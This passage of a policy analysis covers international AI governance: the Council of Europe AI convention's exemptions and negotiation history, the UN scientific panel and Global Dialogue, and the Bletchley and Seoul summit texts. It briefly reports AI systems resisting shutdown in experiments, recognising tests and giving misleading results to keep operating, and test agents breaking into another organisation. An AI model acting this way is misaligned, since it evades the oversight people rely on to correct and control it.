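For all other private companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. A party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but may change the declaration at any time. The drafters explained that other measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet its duty with a code of conduct that companies are free to reject.

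The Treaty Database contains declarations from three signatories:

- **Norway** declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply the principles and obligations to private companies. It added no conditions.
- **Ukraine** chose other appropriate measures when it signed in May 2025, and did not specify them.
- **The European Union** declared when it ratified in May 2026 that it would apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its declaration refers to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there.

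Norway's declaration is the broadest, because the EU's does not mention companies that only develop a system. The EU's is more specific about implementation, since it names an existing law. Ukraine's is hard to assess until the government explains what it will do. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

#### National security and defence

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. According to the drafters, the convention still covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they are intended for civilian use, and ordinary police work when national security is not at stake.

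The convention excludes national defence altogether. This exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. A party may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but it cannot bring its armed forces' defence work within the treaty's scope.

#### Research before release

The convention also does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

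The research clause matters most for a rule on training, because developers train a model before they release it. The clause therefore excludes the period in which an authority under an exit plan would approve, monitor and, if necessary, stop a training run. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to companies, but such a declaration does not remove the exclusion, because the research clause limits those obligations too. Norway could still regulate training under its own law. The convention expressly allows stronger national protection but does not require it.

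The convention might still affect training. The drafters expected a system that comes out of research to comply in principle once it is available, including in how it was designed and developed, so a developer that plans to release a model in a member country has a reason to consider the rules earlier. But rules that apply only once a system is available come too late if the danger arises during training or in a laboratory, and a company may never release a model that it uses for its own research. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so lawyers could argue about whether internal use counts.

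The exception for testing may be more useful. For example, OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A test that can lead to a break-in at another organisation could plausibly interfere with people's privacy, so it might fall under the convention even though the model was unreleased. The government concerned would then have to apply its usual risk measures, but it would not have to stop the test, let alone the earlier training.

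Parties must also exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research. The exclusion for research does not remove this duty, so one government could warn the others about an alarming result under the treaty. But the treaty does not require a developer to tell its government about such a result.

### How the negotiators arrived at this text

An earlier committee spent 2019 to 2021 studying whether a treaty was needed and what it should contain. The CAI first met in April 2022, but the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, slowed the talks until November, when the EU's member states gave it a mandate. According to Hoxtell, serious negotiations began in the spring of 2023, and the Commission and the United States dominated them. The United States was an observer with no vote.

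Governments wrote the text in a drafting group that excluded civil society and companies, partly because negotiating positions had leaked. The public record therefore rarely shows which country proposed what. Hoxtell fills many of these gaps with interviews, but these depend on what people remember and are willing to tell.

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 shows what was still in dispute three months before negotiations ended. Negotiators had put competing versions side by side and much of the disputed wording in brackets.

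| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Full coverage, or weaker duties than for public authorities | Parties must address the risks but may choose how |
| Research | Several versions, one of which kept some research within the treaty | Excluded until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights |
| National security | Four versions, three of them limited to "essential" interests | All national security interests |
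| National defence | Excluded | Excluded |
| Moratorium or ban | Parties must create mechanisms for one | Parties must assess the need for one |
| Reliability | Both versions mention safety | "Quality and security" requirements, as an example |
| Whistleblowers | Parties must protect them | No provision |

Nearly all these changes weakened the treaty. The moratorium clause would have required governments to have a procedure ready for banning a use of AI, but now requires them only to consider whether they need a ban. The loss of the whistleblower clause also matters for exit plans, because MIRI's 2025 draft agreement relies on insiders to report secret projects. Neither clause was settled in December, so governments may never have agreed to them.

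#### The dispute over companies

The United States would accept duties only for public authorities and companies working for them. According to Hoxtell, the American negotiators had little room to go further. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration could use executive orders to direct federal agencies but had little authority over private companies. The Americans wanted the convention to cover other companies only if their government opted in. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the United States.

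The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. It argued that AI could harm people's rights whoever used it, and the EU was preparing to regulate companies under the AI Act in any case. The Commission later proposed a temporary opt-out from certain obligations, according to the National Law Review.

The dispute lasted for most of the negotiations. In 2023, the news site Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* described an American-led push to exclude companies from the treaty. The talks stalled at the meeting of 23–26 January 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

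Hoxtell regards the outcome as a victory for the American opt-in. That is true of the detailed obligations, which apply to companies only if a government opts in. But the Commission also gained, because a government that does not opt in must still address the risks from companies and declare how it will do so.

#### The dispute over national security

The two sides switched positions on national security, where the United States wanted broader coverage. American officials thought a government that abused human rights should not be able to join the treaty and then exempt its security services. They also hoped the treaty would become a global standard, and did not want democracies to set an example by exempting themselves.

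The EU's member states insisted on an exemption for national security. They were also seeking one in the AI Act, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. They won that exemption, and then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also attributes the exemptions for security and defence to the Commission's effort to align the treaty with the AI Act.

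The final exemption is broader than most of the versions in the December draft. Three of the four covered only "essential" national security interests, and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding". All four December versions already referred to international law, three of them in stronger terms than the final text, though Hoxtell may be right to credit civil society with the reference.

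#### The research clause

The clause that matters most for training caused much less disagreement, and Hoxtell calls it a minor area of contention. Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover a system's whole lifecycle, and some asked for mandatory human rights assessments at the design stage. They feared that companies would otherwise develop harmful systems without scrutiny. Governments generally resisted detailed rules on research because they thought these would stifle innovation, and argued that the risks to people's rights appear when somebody uses a system.

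This argument is reasonable for a system that screens job applicants, which cannot discriminate against anyone until an employer uses it. It works less well for a model that might copy itself or attack other computers during development. The negotiators appear to have had the first kind of system in mind.

There is good evidence that governments rejected a wider role for the treaty in research, because one version in the December draft would have kept research within scope where it formed part of designing or developing a system. As far as the draft shows, nobody proposed the main powers in the exit plans, so governments did not reject them. No version in it contains a cap on training, a register of chips, a right of inspection or an international power to halt a project.

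### The objections and the negotiators' reply

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. On the first day of the final session in March 2024, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could be a missed opportunity. It said that the provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently, and that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the Committee of Ministers' instructions.

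The EDPS was also deeply concerned that the draft had no "red lines", meaning uses of AI that it would prohibit from the outset. The earlier committee had broadly supported red lines. The EDPS cited another Council of Europe treaty, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, which has an additional protocol prohibiting human cloning. This precedent shows that a human rights organisation can ban a technical activity outright, so the Council of Europe's purpose does not fully explain why its AI treaty bans nothing.

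The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had to give its opinion before the ministers could adopt the convention. It unanimously called the separate approach to private companies "a significant loophole" and urged all member states to apply the convention to companies in full when they ratified it.

Civil society groups made similar objections. Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was disappointed that the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which she thought had the greatest impact. At the end of the final session, the European network of national human rights institutions criticised the draft's contents and the way the committee had examined it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024). CAIDP joined the statement. The committee took note of it and approved the text.

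Companies had much less reason to object. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those in the talks, but Hoxtell found that private-sector attendance fell considerably after a July 2023 draft. American companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them, and European companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

The negotiators replied that a weaker treaty with many members would achieve more than a strict one with few. The Commission, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries took this view. This carried little risk for them, because the AI Act would protect people in the EU whatever the treaty contained. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, argued that the rules had to be binding but leave countries room to adapt them to their own laws. Hoxtell adds that broad principles may last longer, since governments do not have to renegotiate them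 whenever the technology changes. A compute cap lacks that advantage, but developers can know exactly what it forbids.

The compromise brought in signatures from all five countries that had threatened to stay away, including the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. A strict treaty without the United States would have been of little use for controlling frontier development. But by October 2026 none of the five had ratified, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. China did not take part in the negotiations. The negotiators accepted a weaker text, but so far no country outside the EU has made a binding commitment to it.

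### Legal status in October 2026

On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database still listed only one of the five ratifications the treaty needs, the EU's. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Fifteen of the 21 signatories are member states of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are countries outside the organisation: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member countries, none of which is listed separately. The three ratifications required from member states will therefore probably have to come from the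 fifteen.

This threshold is low enough for a few small states to meet. Ratification by San Marino, Andorra and Liechtenstein would satisfy the requirement for member states, and one more signatory would bring the total to five. But even if all four had ratified on 24 October 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, and it would have bound only those that had ratified it.

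A party can leave the convention at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect after three to four months. The period in MIRI's draft is twelve months, but the convention's duties are so limited that it hardly needs a longer one.

Countries that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only after it enters into force, and only by invitation. The Committee of Ministers issues the invitation, but every existing party must agree, so any one party could keep China out.

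## The UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

In August 2025, United Nations member states agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI, but they took on no duty to limit it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together once a year to discuss policy. The Council of Europe did write duties, but few governments have accepted them so far.

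### From an advisory body to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, traces the idea to his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count that 118 countries, a majority, had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance.

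In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General's advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. It also considered a stronger option, an international AI agency, but did not recommend one at the time. Governments could read the report before they began to negotiate.

Member states took up the two recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted on 22 September 2024. They still had to settle who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue could decide. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first consultation to 17 January 2025 and the fourth revised draft to 17 July. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*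 (2025) of the two bodies.

### What the panel may do

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must consider expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence. The first panel had more than 2,600 candidates, according to an advisory from the United Nations (2026).

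These rules make it hard for one government or company to control the panel. They still allow employees of AI developers to join, and one member works for Google DeepMind. Including them helps the panel because much of the expertise is in those companies, but it also makes the panel depend on honest disclosure.

The panel writes one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when it sees a need. It must synthesise and analyse existing research, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may therefore tell governments how often AI systems have resisted shutdown in experiments, but it may not recommend that governments ban the training of such systems.

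Its work also excludes military AI, so a defence ministry's secret project to build a frontier model would fall outside its remit, although exit plans treat such projects as among the hardest cases. The boundary is unclear for systems with both civilian and military uses. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that followed the talks, warned that the limit could exclude many of them. Major powers have also resisted separate UN talks on military AI. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on the subject in one of the Assembly's committees (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

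The panel's main limitation is that nobody has to give it information. If a company discovered in an internal test that its unreleased model conceals its abilities from evaluators, the panel could ask about the test, since it may consult outside experts informally. But the company could decline to answer, and it may never have told anyone about the test. Under MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, an international body would have seen the code before training and could have demanded a copy of the model. Even the Council of Europe convention, once in force, will require governments to report on what they have done, which the UN resolution does not.

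### What the dialogue may produce

The dialogue meets every year for up to two days, beside an existing UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York. It consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions. The resolution lists seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI;
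- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Loss of control would fit under the first or sixth theme. But the stated purpose of the exercise is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

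Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session, which no government has to agree with. The co-chairs of the second dialogue will then hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact and "further discussions".

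The resolution thus provides for, at most, an agreed list of priorities. No clause lets the dialogue adopt rules or open treaty negotiations. The General Assembly could open such negotiations without waiting for the dialogue, so the dialogue's narrow mandate does not prevent a stronger agreement.

### How the drafts changed

Successive drafts moved back and forth on what the dialogue should lead to, while the panel's mandate became steadily narrower.

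| Text (2025) | Panel | Outcome of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts whom the Secretary-General appoints, plus 40 advisers whom the Assembly elects | Co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 members whom a separate committee appoints | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | 40 members from the Secretary-General's list; reports become "non-prescriptive" | Chapter on AI in the Compact's review |
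| Third revision, 24 June | At most two members of one nationality | Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Military matters excluded from the panel's activities | Declaration that governments negotiate |
| Final text, 26 August | At most two members of one nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings" after consultations |

The first revision went furthest towards a permanent institution. It proposed a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Plenary would have elected half of the committee that chose the panel's members. It would have had no authority over AI developers, but as a standing body of governments it could have taken on further tasks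 later. The Plenary was removed from the text within three weeks. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that an annual discussion in the full Assembly replaced it. The final text allows up to two such discussions a year.

The exclusion of military AI became stricter with each version. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) described the Compact's commitments as non-military. Under the third, issued three weeks later, the resolution itself did not "touch the development or use" of military AI. The fourth extended the exclusion to everything the panel and dialogue do, and that wording stayed in the text.

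The fourth revision of the draft was meant to be final. Costa Rica's Maritza Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish co-facilitator placed it under a silence procedure, which meant it would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. That revision, which the United Nations circulated on 17 July, called for governments to hold "negotiations to elaborate a declaration". At least one delegation presumably objected, because the version governments adopted almost six weeks later calls instead for "consultations" to agree on common understandings.

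#### Who asked for the changes

The documents rarely show which government wanted a change. In a letter accompanying the second revision (United Nations, 2025), the co-facilitators said they had drawn on member states' edits and on compromise proposals, but they named no delegation. Statements by organised groups are more informative.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents businesses, wanted a modest mandate. It responded to the zero draft by asking for a clear statement that the panel would not conduct new research. It also supported non-binding outcomes for the dialogue, so that participants could exchange experience instead of negotiating over wording. The first revision confined the panel to existing research. The ICC may have influenced this, but governments could have had the same idea, since the advisory body had already proposed a panel and a separate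 forum for policy.

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, probably pushed for a firmer outcome, and others appear to have resisted. In mid-June, Global Partners Digital reported that the bloc could not support the draft then under discussion, which offered only a chapter in the Compact's review. A week later, the third revision promised an Assembly resolution. When the Assembly adopted the final text, the Group of 77 (2025) said that it had emphasised "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and a strong intergovernmental framework, but it did not say who had resisted.

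These countries did not necessarily want controls on frontier AI. They stressed national sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in data centres, and help with building their own capacity. Not all civil society groups favoured stronger intergovernmental decisions either. Global Partners Digital wanted the dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states, because it feared that other groups would lose their voice.

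None of these drafts of the UN resolution proposed any of the seven powers in the exit plans. Governments argued over who would choose the experts, where they would report and what sort of text a dialogue might produce, but not over whether an international body could inspect a data centre or stop a training run. The Compact had already given the talks a purpose that did not require those powers. The advisory body's decision on an agency is the nearest thing to a deliberate refusal, and it was made by experts rather than governments.

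### The vote on the panel's members

Agreement weakened once the panel's members were named. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people on Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

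The American representative called the panel and dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Indiana newspaper The Republic, she also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

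The objection is hard to defend as a description of the panel's mandate, since no one cedes authority to a body that is not allowed even to recommend rules. It makes more sense if American officials feared what the panel might lead to. It was also a change of course. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, though it insisted on a vote that same morning on a text about former Soviet states. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the open break at a Security Council meeting in 2025.

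The other reservations were narrower. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour and asked the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". The panel has two Chinese members and two American members, the most the rules allow for either country, although the American government voted against the list.

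### What the panel found

The panel's members wrote their first report in about six weeks, using data up to May 2026, Maria Ressa told reporters at the United Nations on 1 July. Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) summarized the report as a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

#### Safeguards and loss of control

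The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concluded that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks may lead to catastrophe. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had doubled every four to seven months. It described methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped and the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic".

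The panel found that people lack reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory experiments, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use, because researchers often design the situation to provoke it.

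The finding about tests matters more for an international authority, because an inspector who relies on them could approve a dangerous model. Leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. This gives some support to plans that limit training compute, which an inspector can measure without relying on the model's behaviour. The panel does not draw this conclusion, and its mandate would not let it recommend such limits.

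#### What nobody knows yet

The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The panel's own main report comes out once a year, so it will often describe systems that developers have already surpassed. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year, and if it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold. Thematic briefs can shorten the delay, but they cannot supply unpublished evidence.

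Fudan University lists the main gaps the panel acknowledged, which include AI's effects on jobs and productivity, its environmental harms, the risk of chemical and biological misuse, and how well governance tools work in practice. The last two are the most directly relevant to an exit from AI risk. Dozens of instruments already try to build ethics and human rights into AI, but few people measure whether they change anything. A government that wanted to copy the best of them would have little evidence of which ones work.

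Some of this ignorance comes from companies keeping information to themselves. According to Fudan University, the panel listed the information gap between companies and society among the obstacles to testing AI. It pointed to a need for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more assessments by independent third parties. Without a right to data, the panel can describe the gap but can't do anything about it.

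#### A cautious consensus

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different disciplines and countries had to agree on it and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. According to the report's disclaimer, however, it reflects broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Still, the process makes exaggeration less likely, and it may have kept out some well-founded warnings that too few members accepted.

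At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said governments would do the prescribing the following week, at the dialogue in Geneva.

### What the Geneva session produced

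The first dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. They grouped the discussion under four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

Accounts of attendance differ. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reported over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. On either count, far more governments took part than helped write the Council of Europe convention.

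Expectations for the dialogue had also varied. López had described it as a universal forum that should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) was more specific, listing a common framework for evaluating frontier models first among its six suggested outcomes. The framework would have given governments a shared way to judge models, which any later system of approval would need. It would not have let anyone forbid a model, because governments would have kept their sovereignty.

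Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities in his address, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Of these, red lines (uses or forms of AI that everyone forbids) would come closest to a binding limit, but a Secretary-General can only propose them.

The session's formal product was the co-chairs' summary. In the text on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, López and Tammsaar reported four areas of "emerging convergence". The first was that AI holds promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second was that unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. CADE's list of recurring themes adds human rights, the protection of children and international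 cooperation, but does not include loss of control. Delegates heard the panel's warnings, but the main areas of agreement reflect most countries' lack of access to AI and of the means to govern it.

The Geneva meeting did not produce the prescriptions Ressa had expected. The panel leaves recommendations to governments, and the governments met in a forum whose rules did not provide for a joint decision that year.

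### Can bodies without power prepare the way for rules?

Some of the frankest doubts about the UN's role came from its own officials, who have reason to present it as useful. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported their comments from the AI for Good summit, which followed the dialogue in Geneva. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate and expected national rules and company policies to spread across borders instead.

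Another ITU official, Bilel Jamoussi, thought technical standards were the most practical place to begin. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI products, and supporters are now building a testing system around it. Such standards could help an authority compare results from different countries, but would not give it access to laboratories. Whoever writes the standards also influences what counts as safe, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's evaluation effort.

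Critics also question the panel's independence. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, including from companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported fears that this could expose both bodies to political and corporate influence. The donors Fudan University names from the first report are more reassuring. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and a foundation, the Omidyar Network. Contributions must be public, so a large gift from an AI company would at least be visible.

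Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* disputes the panel's claim to stand outside politics, because choosing what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions. That is true, as it would be for any body that had to fit child safety, farming and loss of control into one report. Open procedures, like those the United Kingdom asked for, would let outsiders see how the panel's members make those choices.

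Supporters reply that a binding rule needs groundwork, because states are unlikely to accept limits on a danger they do not believe in and may distrust evidence from a rival government or from AI companies. Ressa hoped that the report would bring UN members "to the same reality". Supporters see the panel's weakness as an asset, since the United States and China can both use a report that does not prescribe policy to either. The UN's climate panel, whose assessments preceded the climate treaties, is usually seen the same way.

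This is a good argument for rules on harms that build up gradually. It is a weaker argument for an exit because of the evidence dilemma the panel itself describes. If a superintelligence escaped control, the decisive evidence would arrive with the catastrophe. MIRI's draft would impose limits before anyone knows where the danger begins. A government that insists on conclusive evidence first has in effect rejected that kind of plan, and better scientific reports would not change its answer. Shared evidence could still help persuade governments that need less than certainty. A report by scientists from 37 countries may do more than another warning from campaigners to create the political will that MIRI's plan still lacks.

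The case for universal membership is more mixed. Both treaty drafts could begin with two states rather than all 193. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An agreement between those two could therefore cover most of the problem at first, and the votes of the other 191 states could not make up for the absence of either.

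An authority would later need other countries' help to stop chips from reaching outsiders and to find hidden sites. Governments that had a voice in the rules would have more reason to help. The panel noted that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so many governments cannot yet judge what they would be agreeing to. The dialogue gives them a place to learn and to object. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for such cooperation are shrinking.

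The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, where governments will consider the panel's first full annual report and try to agree on common understandings. The review of the Compact follows in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when member states may decide whether the two bodies' terms of reference continue. Member states could also widen those terms, if necessary by outvoting the United States. But an Assembly resolution could only ask companies and governments to open their records to the panel, not require them to.

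## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also met outside the UN at a series of AI summits, originally intended, according to TIME, to coordinate global action against threats from advanced AI. AI companies also attended and made their own promises. Nothing agreed at the summits is legally binding, so the choice of verb matters. A government that "resolves" to do something invites criticism if it does not. One that "recognises" a problem has only agreed that it exists, and one that "takes note" of a plan has not endorsed it.

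| Text | Who endorsed it | Furthest the governments went | What they only noted or encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks | Openness by companies |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | "Support" for safety institutes | The companies' commitments |
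| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Plan" to identify thresholds for severe risk | The need for more data on AI agents |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the United States and Britain | "Commitment" to start the UN panel and dialogue | The promises from Bletchley and Seoul |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and 2 organisations, including the United States and China | "Remain committed" to shared aspirations | Nearly every initiative in the text |

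### Bletchley

The first summit produced the plainest statement of the danger. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named problems of control as one possible cause. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

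The Bletchley Declaration made modest commitments. Countries resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective" policies, meaning that each country would write its own and that these might differ. They assigned the cooperation to existing forums and future summits rather than founding a new body.

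The participants also agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they only "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. A company could publish nothing without breaching any government's commitment.

On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and the leaders of several AI companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China was already absent from this more practical discussion.

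### Seoul

Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the governments came closest to agreeing on a trigger, a defined level of danger at which somebody must act. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration, a larger group of ministers adopted a more specific one, and 16 companies made a separate pledge.

#### The ministers' plan

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from the AI Seoul Summit, gives two examples of severe risk. A model might substantially help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The second example is very close to the loss of control that exit plans are meant to prevent.

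The ministers then wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without suitable precautions. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This very cautious wording did not commit them to agree on any threshold, or to do anything when a model crossed one. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as 27 nations committing to work together on severe risks, which is a fair description of the work but could lead readers to expect a limit.

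The ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks in their own jurisdictions to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That phrase seems to leave out models that a company keeps for internal use, much as the research clause in the Council of Europe convention does. The ministers also recognised an increasing role in "promoting" outside evaluations of dangerous models, which is weaker than requiring them.

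China sent representatives to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). Even if the plan had succeeded, China, one of the two governments that matter most for frontier development, would not have backed its thresholds.

#### The companies' pledge

The companies went further than the ministers. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

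This is the only text from the four summits under which anyone might have to stop developing a model. The table below shows who makes each decision.

| Step | Who decides | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds | The company | "Input" from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate" |
| Testing the model | The company | It should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
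| Judging whether safeguards are sufficient | The company | None specified |
| Stopping development or release | The company | None specified |
| Reporting | The company | The public gets a report without sensitive details; governments may get more |
| Penalties | Nobody | None |

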